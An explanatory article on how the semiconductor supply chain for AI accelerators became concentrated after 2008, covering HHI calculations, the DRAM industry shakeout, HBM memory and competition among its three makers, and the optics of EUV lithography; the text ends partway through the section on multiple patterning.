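# How semiconductor supply chain concentration changed after 2008 and why that created AI chokepoints

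## What goes into an AI chip, and what makes one step a chokepoint?

An AI accelerator is a chip package built to train or run AI models. The best known are Nvidia's data-centre GPUs (graphics processing units, a kind of chip first sold for video games). Google designs its own, the TPU, and the Chinese company Huawei sells the Ascend line. AI developers need very large numbers of accelerators, sometimes hundreds of thousands in one system, because what a model can do depends heavily on compute, the number of computing operations used to train and run it.

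Specialised firms in the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands each do part of the work of making an AI chip. Between the 2008 financial crisis and 2026, several steps ended up with three or fewer suppliers. A step is a chokepoint when a government can order its only supplier to refuse a customer who has no ready substitute. The United States has used export controls at such chokepoints to restrict China's supply of AI chips.

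### From design to data centre

Nvidia owns no chip factories. It says in its fiscal 2026 annual report that TSMC of Taiwan and Samsung of South Korea make its chips. Nvidia buys memory from Samsung, SK Hynix (also South Korean) and the American company Micron, and relies on TSMC's CoWoS technology to join the chips and memory. Contractors such as Hon Hai and Wistron then assemble and test the finished products.

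Engineers first use design software, sold mostly by Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA, to lay out and check circuits of billions of transistors. The main chip in an accelerator is a logic chip, which computes rather than stores data. A foundry, a company that makes chips designed by others, produces it in a factory called a fab. The fab makes many chips at once on a wafer, a silicon disc usually 300 mm across. It needs very pure gases and chemicals, and photoresist, a light-sensitive coating that comes largely from Japanese firms. Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, cites an estimate by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy economies, that making a chip can take more than a thousand process steps and, for some types, as many as 500 specialised chemicals.

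Lithography prints the circuit. A machine projects a pattern of light onto the photoresist, other machines etch the pattern into the material underneath or add new material, and the fab repeats this layer after layer. Shorter wavelengths can print finer patterns. Immersion DUV machines use deep ultraviolet light of 193 nm and hold a film of water between the lens and the wafer. Fabs can print finer patterns with these machines through multiple patterning, which prints one layer in several exposures. EUV machines use extreme ultraviolet light of 13.5 nm, and only ASML, a Dutch company, sells them.

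Chipmakers name each manufacturing generation, or node, in nanometres, though the number no longer gives the size of any one feature. The leading edge is the newest node in volume production. According to the OECD's *The chip landscape*, a fab needs immersion DUV for nodes of 40 nm and below and EUV for nodes of 5 nm and below, and the logic chips in cloud AI accelerators are now made at the 5, 4 and 3 nm nodes.

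A fast logic chip is of little use if data reaches it too slowly. Ordinary computers keep their working data in DRAM chips some distance from the processor. Accelerators use high-bandwidth memory, or HBM, which manufacturers make by stacking DRAM chips and wiring them together vertically. Advanced packaging then places these stacks right beside the logic chips and connects them so closely that they work as one device. Yield, the share of chips that work, matters more here than at earlier steps because one bad joint can ruin an expensive logic chip and several good memory stacks.

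After that, the contractors mount the packages on boards, build the boards into servers and racks, and connect the racks with networking equipment. Most AI developers rent these systems from a cloud company such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google.

### How concentrated each step is

Economists and competition authorities usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, or HHI. It is the sum of the squares of every supplier's market share in percent:

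HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index adds up the squares of firms' market shares, so five firms with 20 percent each score 5 × 20² = 2,000, and a monopoly scores the maximum, 100² = 10,000. Because shares are squared, one large firm dominates the total. A 90 percent share alone contributes 8,100 points. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* page calls a market moderately concentrated between 1,000 and 1,800 points and highly concentrated above 1,800.

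Studies of the chip industry, the cloud and mining tend to use different units, which makes the layers hard to compare. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, put the layers on a single index, with values as of July 2026. The table shows a selection of these values, and its last column is 10,000 divided by the index.

| Layer | Shares counted by | Leading share | HHI | Equivalent equal suppliers |
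|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier AI models | firm | 19% | about 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Cloud infrastructure | firm | 63% (top three) | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| Chip design software | firm | 74% (top three) | 2,030 | 4.9 |
| HBM | firm | about 57% | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced packaging (CoWoS) | firm | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Gallium, a metal used in some chips | country | 99% (China) | 9,804 | 1.0 |
| EUV lithography | firm | 100% (ASML) | about 10,000 | 1.0 |

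Model developers and cloud providers, the companies people argue about most, have the lowest concentration scores, and the scores for physical inputs are several times higher.

Akimitsu calculated each index by squaring the published market share of every supplier that a source named and adding the squares. He left out the small unnamed remainder, so each result is a lower bound. The omission hardly matters for packaging, where a single rival holding the other 10 percent would raise the index only from 8,100 to 8,200. He also graded every figure by how directly it had been observed. The gallium figure comes from official statistics. The cloud figure uses revenue as a proxy for installed computing capacity, the model figure comes from one routing service that passes users' requests to different models, and several of the chip figures are analysts' estimates that change from quarter to quarter.

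For some steps, Akimitsu could find only the leading share. One firm supplies about 86 percent of AI accelerators, which implies a concentration index of at least 7,396. His figure for leading-edge logic, 92 percent in Taiwan, comes from a 2021 report and is best treated as dated. It also depends heavily on how the market is defined. The OECD counted fab capacity for all logic below 20 nm in September 2025 and found 1.55 million wafers a month in Taiwan, 0.84 million in the United States and 0.39 million in China (converted to the older eight-inch wafer size). Taiwan still leads under this broader definition, but with far less than 92 percent. Across all types of chips, the ten largest companies hold only about half of world capacity. Akimitsu deliberately defined his markets narrowly, at the point where a buyer can no longer switch to a substitute, which seems right for a question about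 AI accelerators.

*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) also finds hardware among the most concentrated parts of the supply chain, using a quite different method. It draws on some 13,000 public documents and computes an HHI from the number of reported relationships each company had, such as supply deals, partnerships and investments. Compute and hardware scored higher than AI models or data. The level was low, equivalent to about 18 firms with equal shares, but this count gives a small contract the same weight as a huge one. Cen and colleagues expect that weighting by revenue would show more concentration.

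### When concentration becomes power

A high index is only a reason to look more closely at a step. In *Beyond TSMC and EUV*, Lin reviewed a database of chip inputs, with data from about 2021, and found several that a few countries dominate without gaining much from it. Production of the furnaces that grow silicon crystals is highly concentrated, but the furnaces are fairly simple and another country could probably learn to build them. Japan had 88 percent of the market for wafer handlers, which would give an index above 7,700, but the technology is relatively simple and the United States, South Korea, Taiwan, France and China also make them.

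In such cases, the time needed to get a substitute is what matters. Besides market share, Marciniak lists four factors that determine this: the cost of switching, the time a customer needs to test and approve a new supplier's product, the stocks on hand, and the time needed to build new capacity. A buyer whose stockpile lasts until an alternative is built loses little besides money.

Gallium and EUV machines are next to each other at the top of the table, but gallium supply would be much easier to expand. Gallium is a trace by-product of refining aluminium ore, and according to an assessment that Akimitsu cites, existing ore streams could yield five times current production if refineries installed recovery equipment, which would take money and some years. EUV machines have no comparable untapped source. Existing factories also offer little backup for making logic and memory chips, because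 most are specialised. The OECD identified 48 fabs able to make logic below 20 nm, and 96 percent of them make nothing else. Of the 79 that can make ordinary memory, more than 88 percent make only memory. A government that loses access to advanced logic cannot simply switch its memory fabs or older logic fabs to making it.

Counting by firm and by country can also give opposite impressions of the same market. Design software has a concentration index of 2,030 by firm, which is only just inside the highly concentrated range and below the 2,500 threshold that US authorities used until 2023. A chip designer can make three vendors compete for its business. But in the data Lin used, American suppliers held 96 percent of the market, which gives an index of at least 9,216 by country. Competition among the three vendors therefore gives very little protection to a designer that Washington wants to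 cut off.

The country index can never be lower than the firm index for the same market, because squaring the sum of two shares gives a bigger number than squaring each share and adding the results. For HBM, a split of 57, 22 and 21 percent reproduces Akimitsu's 4,174. If the smallest of those shares is the American one, grouping the two South Korean makers would raise the index to about 6,700. As he acknowledges, he counts minerals by country and everything else by firm. This is part of the reason minerals score so high, but it doesn't affect the order of the chip-making steps, since he counts all of those by firm.

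A monopolist normally wants to sell, so its position becomes political leverage only when a government has the legal authority and the will to stop a sale. China had both for gallium. It required export licences from 2023 and banned shipments to the United States in 2024, and the price outside China rose sharply. With a company like ASML, it is less obvious which government is in charge. The firm is Dutch, its customers are mostly abroad, and, as Marciniak points out, it depends on outside suppliers of optics and lasers.

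This dependence runs both ways along the whole chain, so a country that cuts off another will usually hurt itself too. According to *Supply Chain Disruptions, the Structure of Production Networks* (2025), one country has a large advantage when it can disrupt a supply chain on which the other's output depends heavily, while its own production is spread across many chains. Such lopsided relationships seem to be the norm in world trade. In *Economic Power in International Trade*, Bhattathiripad and Veetil (2026) simulated 3,160 trade cuts, one for every pair of 80 economies. In the median pair, one side lost more than four times as much as the other. Their model has only fifty industries per country, far too few to isolate a step like EUV or HBM, so it supports the general idea but cannot measure any particular chokepoint.

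### Why losing an input matters more than its price

Monopolies usually worry economists because they raise prices. Akimitsu argues that for the inputs at the far end of the AI chain this is the wrong worry. Let C be the cost of making one unit of a product, p the price of an input and θ the share of C that goes on that input. Then

∂ ln C / ∂ ln p = θ

In words, a 1 percent rise in the input's price raises the product's cost by θ percent. Suppose a metal accounts for a thousandth of the cost of a chip. If its price doubles, the chip costs 0.1 percent more to make, and even a tenfold increase adds less than 1 percent. But if the metal is unobtainable and nothing can replace it, the chip can't be made. The damage from a cut-off therefore doesn't depend on how much buyers used to spend on the input. *Supply Chain Disruptions* reaches a similar result from a model of trade, in which withholding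 a good is especially powerful if the good takes little labour to make, one country more or less monopolises it, and labour-intensive industries in the target country need it.

The argument is convincing for minerals, where Akimitsu demonstrates it, but weaker for HBM and packaging, which are not trace ingredients and for which he gives no cost shares. He also notes that hardware accounts for most of the total cost of owning an AI data centre, so more expensive accelerators do make compute more expensive. Suppliers at these concentrated steps can therefore also do harm by raising prices. Still, an AI developer can pay more and carry on, perhaps with fewer chips. It has no such choice if every supplier must refuse to sell to it, which is why governments have relied on refusal.

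### Why the account begins in 2008

The 2008 financial crisis is a somewhat arbitrary starting point, since parts of the industry had been losing competitors for years. It is useful because memory and advanced logic still had many more makers than they do now, no commercial chips had been made with EUV, and neither HBM nor CoWoS was on the market. Hardly anyone was buying chips for AI. Nvidia had introduced CUDA, the software platform that opened its graphics chips to other kinds of computing, in 2006. But it dates the start of modern AI to 2012, when AlexNet, a neural network trained on its GPUs, won an image-recognition contest. Demand for AI therefore did not cause the decline in the number of chipmakers that began in the years just after 2008.

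## Why do only three companies make the memory AI chips need?

Every HBM stack in an AI accelerator consists of DRAM chips, so only companies that make good DRAM can supply HBM. In 2008 ten companies shared almost the whole DRAM market. By 2013 Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron held more than 90 percent of it, and Nvidia now buys its HBM from the same three. Most of their competitors failed or shrank because of the economics of ordinary memory, before AI developers were buying any HBM.

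### How a glut ruins memory makers

DRAM is a commodity. Manufacturers follow common standards, so a computer maker can replace one company's chips with another's and usually buys whichever cost less per gigabyte. Most of a manufacturer's costs are fixed, since it has to pay for the fab and its machines whether or not they run. According to McKinsey's *Memory*, an analysis of the industry up to 2015, whenever demand fell, firms cut prices sharply to win customers but kept their fabs running at full capacity, which made the oversupply worse.

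For a single firm this made sense. Suppose a chip takes 50 cents of materials, power and labour, and the firm's fixed costs come to another dollar per chip. If the price drops to 80 cents, the firm loses 70 cents on every chip it sells. If it stops production, it loses the full dollar. So it keeps producing, its competitors do the same, and the price can stay below full cost until one of them runs out of cash.

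New capacity also tends to arrive late because a fab takes years to plan, build and equip. A company that invests during a shortage may start production after the shortage has ended. McKinsey cites figures showing that world capacity for DRAM and flash (the memory that stores data in phones and solid-state drives) grew from about 850,000 wafers a month in 2005 to about 2.1 million in 2008. The glut was obvious well before the financial crisis, and Fortune (2007) reported that the average price of a megabit of DRAM fell 39 percent in the second quarter of 2007 alone.

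Then the financial crisis cut demand for computers. The market research firm TrendForce's *WW DRAM Q3 market revenue drops 2.4%, reaches 63.55 billion, says DRAMeXchange* (2008) estimated that the industry would supply 67 percent more bits in 2008 than in 2007, at an average price 55 percent lower. That implied a fall in revenue of about a quarter (1.67 × 0.45 ≈ 0.75). Samsung was the only memory maker to make a profit in the third quarter, and most Taiwanese makers had operating margins between −48 and −70 percent. According to *Elpida Memory*, a history of the Japanese manufacturer of that name, a one-gigabit chip that had once sold for $6 was selling for less than 60 cents by December, below even Samsung's production cost.

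### From ten makers to three

The table below compares companies' shares of DRAM revenue in 2008, when the shakeout began, with their latest shares. The 2008 figures are the revised ones in TrendForce's *4Q08 WW DRAM vendor revenue declines 40%, says DRAMeXchange* (2009). The 2026 figures are TrendForce's, as reported in Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026), except for the Chinese company CXMT, whose share comes from Counterpoint, another research firm.

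| Company | Third quarter 2008 | Third quarter 2026 | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung (South Korea) | 25.5% | 37.8% | Still the largest |
| Hynix, now SK Hynix (South Korea) | 19.9% | 28.7% | Survived with help from its banks |
| Elpida (Japan) | 15.8% | – | Went bankrupt in 2012; Micron bought it |
| Micron (United States) | 11.7% | 20.6% | Bought Elpida |
| Qimonda (Germany) | 8.0% | – | Became insolvent in 2009 |
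| Nanya (Taiwan) | 5.7% | 2.2% | Makes mostly older types of DRAM |
| Powerchip, now PSMC (Taiwan) | 4.3% | 0.1% | Now mainly a foundry |
| ProMOS (Taiwan) | 3.6% | – | Left the market |
| Winbond (Taiwan) | 1.6% | 0.8% | Makes mostly older types of DRAM |
| CXMT (China) | – | about 9% | Entered after the shakeout |
| Others | 3.9% | about 1% | |
| HHI | about 1,560 | about 2,760 | |

The DRAM market went from moderately concentrated in 2008 to highly concentrated in 2026 on the US Justice Department's scale. Its concentration index was equivalent to that of a market with 6.4 equal suppliers in 2008 and 3.6 in 2026. The 2008 figure is uncertain because research firms disagreed about Samsung's market share. TrendForce put it at 25.9 percent for the second quarter of 2008, while iSuppli put it above 30 percent.

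Qimonda, a German company spun off from the chipmaker Infineon, was the first large maker to fail. It was in trouble before the crisis, with its share of the DRAM market falling from 16 to 9 percent in the two years to mid-2008, according to iSuppli figures published in Evertiq's *Feast and Famine in Q2 for DRAM Suppliers*. In December 2008 the German state of Saxony, where Qimonda had its main factory, agreed in principle to lend it €150 million. Portugal, where it had another plant, was to add €100 million and Infineon €75 million. But the DRAM business had deteriorated further in the last quarter of 2008, and the parties could no longer agree on a package, according to Infineon's *Qimonda commences insolvency proceedings* (2009).

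By then Qimonda needed another €300 million. Saxony refused to pay more and talks with the federal government failed, according to DW's *Qimonda Insolvency* (2009). The Local's *Qimonda files for insolvency protection* (2009) reported that Qimonda could get a further €280 million in state guarantees only if it first found the missing money. Qimonda filed for insolvency on 23 January 2009 and closed its American fabs. The surviving companies quickly took over its customers. By the third quarter of 2009 Samsung had 31.1 percent of the market and Hynix 23 percent, according to DRAMeXchange's *WW DRAM Revenue increases 40.7% in 3Q09*.

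Elpida survived three years longer. It was created in 1999 by merging NEC's and Hitachi's DRAM businesses, a deal that Japan's trade ministry strongly backed, according to *Collapse of Elpida Tarnishes Hopes for Industrial Policy Revival*. Elpida lost ¥178.9 billion in the year to March 2009. That June it became the first ordinary company to qualify for support under a revised industrial revitalisation law, and the state-owned Development Bank of Japan invested ¥30 billion in it.

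On 27 February 2012 Elpida filed for bankruptcy with debts of ¥448 billion, at the time the largest failure of a Japanese manufacturer (Associated Press, 2012). The company blamed the strong yen, tough competition and floods in Thailand. Thailand was a major producer of hard drives, and computer makers that couldn't get them built fewer computers and needed less DRAM.

Micron won the bidding for Elpida in May 2012, agreed to buy it for $2.5 billion in July, and completed the purchase in July 2013. TrendForce's *Elpida Joins Micron Camp, Three Major DRAM Players Emerge* (2012) puts the two companies' market shares at 11.6 and 12.4 percent in the first quarter of 2012. A merger of firms with shares a and b raises the HHI by (a + b)² − a² − b², or 2ab, so this merger added about 288 points.

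Micron now has 20.6 percent of DRAM revenue, down from the 27.5 percent that it and the company it bought had together in the third quarter of 2008. The South Korean makers' combined share rose from 45 to 66.5 percent over the same period.

### Why state aid didn't save them

The sums were small compared with the losses. Elpida's ¥30 billion was about a sixth of its loss in the previous financial year. Qimonda's €325 million package (about $450 million) equaled about four months of sales at its late-2008 rate, after sales had just fallen 40 percent in a single quarter.

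More money might not have helped Elpida much, though, because its competitors were getting it too. In early 2009 IEEE Spectrum reported that Taiwan was planning to offer its memory makers NT$200 billion (about $6 billion), while a group of shareholders led by Korea Exchange Bank was offering Hynix 500 billion won ($386 million) and more time to repay its debts. Many analysts worried that the rescues would only prolong the shakeout. *Taking ¥30bn of state preferred shares under the Industrial Revitalisation Act (2009)*, a study of the Elpida rescue, reaches a similar conclusion. By 2009 every maker except Samsung depended on support from its government or its banks, so more money would only have kept Elpida in the war of attrition for longer, because the excess capacity that caused the losses remains when every government keeps its own firm's fabs running.

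Aid also did little to lower costs. A memory maker lowers its cost per bit by moving to a finer manufacturing process that fits more bits on each wafer, and it has to pay for that in bad years as well as good ones. According to The Register's *Micron's Elpida buy is GO for $2.5bn*, the smaller makers fell because they could not fund new processes during a glut, so they came out of it with higher costs than the leaders and did worse in the next one. Samsung had the largest investment budget in the industry, and by the third quarter of 2011 it had a record 45 percent of the market, according to Tom's Hardware's *Samsung Posts Record 45% Share of DRAM Market*.

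That explanation fits Qimonda better than Elpida, which TrendForce judged in 2012 was not far behind the South Koreans in yield or new processes. Elpida's particular problem was the exchange rate. In the last quarter of 2008, according to TrendForce, the won fell 28 percent against the dollar while the yen rose. Samsung's DRAM revenue therefore fell 43 percent in dollars but only 25 percent in won, the currency in which it paid many of its costs. Hynix's fell 39 percent in dollars and 18 percent in won. Each dollar of Elpida's sales, by contrast, bought fewer yen to pay Japanese wages and debts.

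Hynix is evidence that the rescues were not all pointless, because its creditors carried it through the crisis and it later became the leading maker of HBM. It entered the crisis with a fifth of the market and a falling currency, so it had a better chance than Elpida of making money once prices recovered. Aid seems to have helped firms that needed time but not those that needed lower costs, though this judgement rests on a handful of companies that differed in many other ways. Taiwan's planned alliance with Elpida never happened, and its remaining makers together have about 3 percent of the market.

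Business improved almost immediately for the three large survivors. McKinsey found that operating margins across the memory industry stayed above 15 percent from the second quarter of 2013 and reached 25 percent in 2015. The companies told investors that they would put profit ahead of market share, and DRAM wafer capacity was 15 percent lower in 2015 than in 2008. Later gluts have not driven out any of the three.

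### How HBM works

The amount of data that memory can deliver each second is its bandwidth, and it depends on the number of data lines and the speed of each one:

bandwidth in bytes per second = data lines × bits per second on each line ÷ 8

In an ordinary server, DRAM sits on separate modules, and data travels several centimetres across a circuit board that has room for only a limited number of wires. HBM is fast mainly because it has far more wires.

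| Memory | Data lines | Speed of each line | Bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| One common DDR5 module (ordinary server DRAM) | 64 | 6.4 gigabits/s | 51 gigabytes/s |
| One HBM3E stack | 1,024 | 9.6 gigabits/s | 1,229 gigabytes/s |
| One Samsung HBM4 stack | 2,048 | 11.7 gigabits/s | 2,995 gigabytes/s |

To make a stack, the manufacturer etches tiny holes through each DRAM chip and fills them with metal, forming vertical connections called through-silicon vias. It then grinds the chips very thin, piles up eight, twelve or sixteen of them, and bonds each to the one below so that the vias line up. A base die at the bottom handles traffic between the stack and the accelerator's logic chip. The finished stack sits right beside the logic chip, which leaves room for thousands of short wires between them. Short wires also use less energy per bit than longer ones.

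Bandwidth is especially important for running a language model. To produce each word or piece of a word, the accelerator typically has to read all the model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training. If a model has 70 billion parameters of one byte each, eight HBM3E stacks could deliver all 70 gigabytes in about 7 milliseconds, or some 140 times a second. Eight DDR5 modules would take 171 milliseconds and could deliver them about six times a second. Operators serve many users in the same pass, which reduces the reading needed per user, but slow memory still leaves an expensive logic chip idle much of the time.

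The price of this design is a lower yield. If each layer in a stack works with probability y, including its bond to the next layer, and the layers fail independently, then a stack of n layers works with probability

Y = yⁿ

With y at 99 percent, 89 percent of twelve-layer stacks work. With y at 98 percent, 78 percent of twelve-layer stacks work, and 72 percent of sixteen-layer stacks. Manufacturers do better than the formula predicts because they test chips before stacking them and build in spare connections. But grinding and bonding can still damage a good chip, and one bad layer may force the manufacturer to throw away the whole stack. The vias also take up space, so a wafer yields fewer bits as HBM than as ordinary DRAM even when every chip works.

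For years few buyers thought high-bandwidth memory (HBM) was worth paying for. AMD, an American chip designer, sold the first graphics card with HBM in 2015, using stacks from SK Hynix, but most graphics cards kept using cheaper memory. Nvidia put HBM in a data-centre accelerator in 2016. Demand rose sharply when AI developers began to train and run large language models, and SK Hynix was in the best position to meet it. The company built a commanding lead as a main supplier to Nvidia of two generations of the memory, HBM3 and HBM3E (Jie, 2026, *Samsung narrows HBM gap with SK hynix*).

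### Why newcomers stayed out

After earlier gluts, new firms had replaced the ones that left. Nam Hyung Kim, iSuppli's chief DRAM analyst, told IEEE Spectrum in 2009 that he had therefore never believed the industry would shrink to two or three companies, and that he expected a Chinese entrant within five years. But a new leading-edge fab could cost $10 billion by the mid-2010s, up from $1.7 billion in 2001, according to McKinsey. No serious competitor had appeared in a decade. CXMT eventually entered with Chinese state backing, but it only began volume production in 2019.

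HBM made entry even harder. A newcomer would have to learn to make up-to-date DRAM and then learn to stack it. Making the DRAM takes a fab, patents and years of practice at raising yields. A company that only knew how to stack chips would have to buy its DRAM from one of the three firms it wanted to compete with.

The current generation, HBM4, shows how much the underlying DRAM matters. Samsung built its version with the newest DRAM process, 1c, while its competitors began with the older 1b, according to *삼성전자, 2Q HBM 점유율 21%→33% '껑충'* (박, 2026). The newer process stores more data in the same area and uses less power, but yields are hard to stabilise at first because the manufacturer has less experience with it. Samsung also made the base die in its own 4 nm logic fab. Its HBM4 runs at 11.7 gigabits a second on each line, 22 percent faster than the best HBM3E.

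Being a large DRAM maker did not guarantee success in HBM. In the second quarter of 2025, Samsung had a third of all DRAM revenue but only 15 percent of HBM revenue, less than Micron. Only companies that survived the shakeout could try to make HBM, and how much each one sold depended on its skill in stacking and its relations with Nvidia.

### Samsung catches up with SK Hynix

Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) gives the three companies' shares of HBM revenue by quarter. The last column gives the resulting HHI.

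| Quarter | SK Hynix | Samsung | Micron | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second, 2025 | 64% | 15% | 21% | 4,762 |
| Third, 2025 | 56% | 23% | 21% | 4,106 |
| Fourth, 2025 | 57% | 22% | 21% | 4,174 |
| First, 2026 | 58% | 21% | 21% | 4,246 |
| Second, 2026 | 50% | 33% | 18% | 3,913 |

Akimitsu's value of 4,174 is for the end of 2025. The HBM market has since become somewhat less concentrated, with the index falling to 3,913. With only three suppliers, the index can't go below 3,333, the score for three equal shares, so HBM is already fairly close to the lowest concentration possible without a fourth maker. Nvidia can get the three to compete for its orders more easily than it could a year earlier, but it has no other supplier.

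The market became more concentrated by country over the same year. Some of Samsung's gain in share came from Micron, so the combined share of the two South Korean companies rose from 79 to about 83 percent, and a concentration index that groups suppliers by nationality rose from about 6,700 to about 7,200. The controls on HBM exports to China that the United States introduced in December 2024 therefore depend a little more on South Korea's cooperation than before.

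The move to a new generation of memory, HBM4, explains much of Samsung's gain. Samsung began shipping HBM4 commercially in February 2026. TrendForce reported in June that SK Hynix had trouble with the timing of data signals in its own version, which delayed customers' approval and pushed full production back to the third quarter. In the meantime, SK Hynix switched some of its capacity to ordinary DRAM. In July, just after Samsung had gained 12 percentage points in three months, SK Hynix told investors that rivals could not quickly copy its experience, yields and customer trust.

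Samsung may have overtaken SK Hynix in HBM revenue in the third quarter. The investment firm Bernstein estimated Samsung's HBM revenue at $8.7 billion, up 33 percent from the previous quarter, and SK Hynix's at $7.6 billion, up 11 percent (권, 2026, *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*). Neither company had published its results yet, so Bernstein based its estimates on South Korean export statistics. Samsung packages its HBM in one province and SK Hynix produces HBM in two others, so the place of origin suggests which company made the exported memory.

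The estimate doesn't agree well with Counterpoint's figures. If Bernstein's growth rates are right, the two companies were almost level in the second quarter, at about $6.5 billion and $6.8 billion. But in Counterpoint's figures for that quarter, SK Hynix's share was 50% larger than Samsung's. Applying Bernstein's growth rates to Counterpoint's shares would leave SK Hynix well ahead.

Samsung's own account also suggests a smaller change. It told investors on 29 October that its share of HBM appeared to have reached its share of all DRAM, according to 권 (2026), in *삼성전자 "내년 HBM 물량 완판...고객사 추가 공급 요청 지속*. That would be about 38 percent, leaving 62 percent for the other two companies, so SK Hynix would be behind Samsung only if Micron had jumped from 18 percent to more than 24. The gap has clearly narrowed a lot, but it remains uncertain who led in the third quarter.

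The bank UBS forecasts that Samsung will ship 41 percent of HBM bits in 2027 and SK Hynix 39 percent. Counterpoint also expects Samsung to take first place. Samsung has already sold all the HBM it plans to make in 2027.

### Who makes the rest of the world's DRAM

In the third quarter of 2026, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron earned 87.1 percent of the revenue from all kinds of DRAM. Nanya, Winbond and PSMC earned about 3 percent, or $5.9 billion of TrendForce's $192.6 billion total. Nearly all of the remainder, which was just under 10 percent, went to the Chinese company CXMT. Counterpoint puts CXMT's share at 9 percent, up from 5 percent a year earlier. *中 CXMT, 3분기 D램 점유율 9%…1년 만에 두 배 가까이 성장* (박, 2026) gives the company's reported quarterly revenue as 118.7 billion yuan. At roughly seven yuan to the dollar, that is also about 9 percent of TrendForce's total, which supports Counterpoint's estimate.

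CXMT is a fourth supplier of some size for ordinary DRAM, but Nvidia has no comparable fourth supplier for HBM. CXMT is working on HBM but does not yet appear in Counterpoint's table of HBM revenue.

HBM brings in only about a tenth of DRAM revenue, based on Bernstein's estimates of $16.3 billion for Samsung and SK Hynix combined and assuming Micron's share is similar to before. That proportion has been falling, even though HBM revenue nearly doubled in a year, because ordinary DRAM prices rose much faster. This is one reason SK Hynix, the company most dependent on HBM, lost share of the overall DRAM market in the second quarter. According to ICTbusiness' *AI Demand Reshapes DRAM Rankings in 2Q26*, HBM prices were lower than a year before.

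AI also drives much of the demand for ordinary DRAM. Programs that carry out long tasks on their own need more general-purpose processors alongside the accelerators, and those processors use ordinary memory. 凤凰网's *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%* (2026), which summarises Counterpoint's November report, gives the example of Nvidia's Vera Rubin racks, which have 1.5 terabytes of DRAM per processor socket. AI developers therefore depend on the big three for ordinary DRAM as well as HBM, and HBM competes with other products for space in their fabs.

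The result is a shortage, the reverse of the 2008 glut. DRAM revenue in the third quarter was 369 percent higher than a year earlier, while shipments in bits grew by only about 4 percent. A gigabit sold for $1.90 on average, more than three times the price at the bottom of the 2008 glut, despite 18 years of technical progress. Buyers now worry more about getting memory than about its price.

Even Nvidia, whose revenue more than doubled in a year, expected more expensive memory to reduce its gross margin to between 71 and 72 percent in the fourth quarter, according to 이 (2026), in *"엔비디아도 못 피한 원가 압박"···삼성·SK하이닉스, 가격 협상력 커졌다*. With margins that high, it can absorb the increase. TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* estimates that the three surviving memory makers will generate about $300 billion of free cash flow in 2026, compared with the $2.5 billion Micron earlier paid for an eighth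 of the world's DRAM business.

Profits this large have always drawn new capacity into the industry, and CXMT, with a gross margin of nearly 90 percent in the third quarter, has money to expand. But Counterpoint does not expect the main new fabs to start production until 2028. TrendForce expects price rises to slow before then, partly because large customers' long-term contracts cap the price of nearly half the memory they buy.

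## Why does one company make every EUV lithography machine?

The new DRAM fabs that could ease the memory shortage will need EUV machines, as do the fabs that make logic chips for AI accelerators, and ASML is the only supplier. Its two main rivals in lithography, Nikon and Canon of Japan, gave up on EUV before either had brought a machine to market. The machine was very hard to build, and by the time it was nearly ready, ASML was already earning most of the industry's income from sales of the previous generation of lithography machines.

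### How small a machine can print

The finest pattern that a lithography machine can print in one exposure depends on its light and its optics:

half-pitch = k₁ × λ / NA

The half-pitch is half the distance from one line to the next in a dense pattern, or the width of one line when lines and gaps are equally wide. λ is the wavelength of the light. NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the optics can collect and focus. The factor k₁ covers everything else, such as the illumination angle and the design of the mask (the plate that carries the circuit pattern).

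For a single exposure, k₁ can't go below 0.25. A mask with fine, regular lines splits light into several beams, and finer lines send the beams further apart. The optics have to catch at least two neighbouring beams, because one beam alone can't form an image of the lines. If the lines repeat at a distance p, the sines of the two beams' angles differ by λ/p, and the optics can accept a difference of at most 2NA. So p can't be smaller than λ/(2NA), which means p/2 can't be smaller than 0.25 λ/NA. CXRO's *EUV Lithography Science*, from a research centre at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, uses this limit to rate the centre's experimental machines.

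The table applies the formula to machines now in use, with k₁ values that a fab can achieve in practice. High-NA is ASML's newest kind of EUV machine, with wider optics.

| Machine | λ | NA | k₁ | Half-pitch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV | 193 nm | 1.35 | 0.28 | 40 nm |
| EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.33 | 0.30 | 12 nm |
| High-NA EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.55 | 0.30 | 7.4 nm |

Immersion machines are already close to their limit. Even with k₁ at 0.25, they would reach a half-pitch of only 36 nm. EUV's wavelength is 14 times shorter, but its half-pitch is only about three times smaller, largely because EUV optics collect a much narrower cone of light than immersion lenses.

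Despite the name, the finest wires on a 7 nm chip have a half-pitch of roughly 20 nm, which is too small for a single immersion exposure but easy for EUV.

### Printing one layer several times

Before EUV machines were ready, chipmakers got below 40 nm with multiple patterning. In the simplest version, the fab prints every second line, etches it, coats the wafer again and prints the remaining lines in the gaps. The second set must be within a few nanometres of its proper place, or some gaps will be too narrow.

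Another version avoids most of this alignment problem. The fab prints a set of lines, covers their sides with a thin film and then removes the lines, which leaves two strips of film for each line. Doing this twice gives four strips per line. But the method produces only long parallel strips, so the fab needs more exposures to cut them into useful shapes.

ASML once estimated that a 7 nm chip takes 34 lithography steps with immersion DUV alone and 9 with EUV. *The world's most complex machine* (2026), a history of ASML published by Works in Progress, similarly says that one EUV exposure can replace three or four rounds of patterning at that node. At 5 nm, a fab without EUV might need as many as a hundred steps, according to the same history.

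Each extra exposure needs its own mask, coating and etching, so the wafer spends longer in the fab and is more likely to pick up a defect. If every step ruined one chip in a thousand, 9 steps would ruin 0.9 percent and 34 steps would ruin 3.3 percent.

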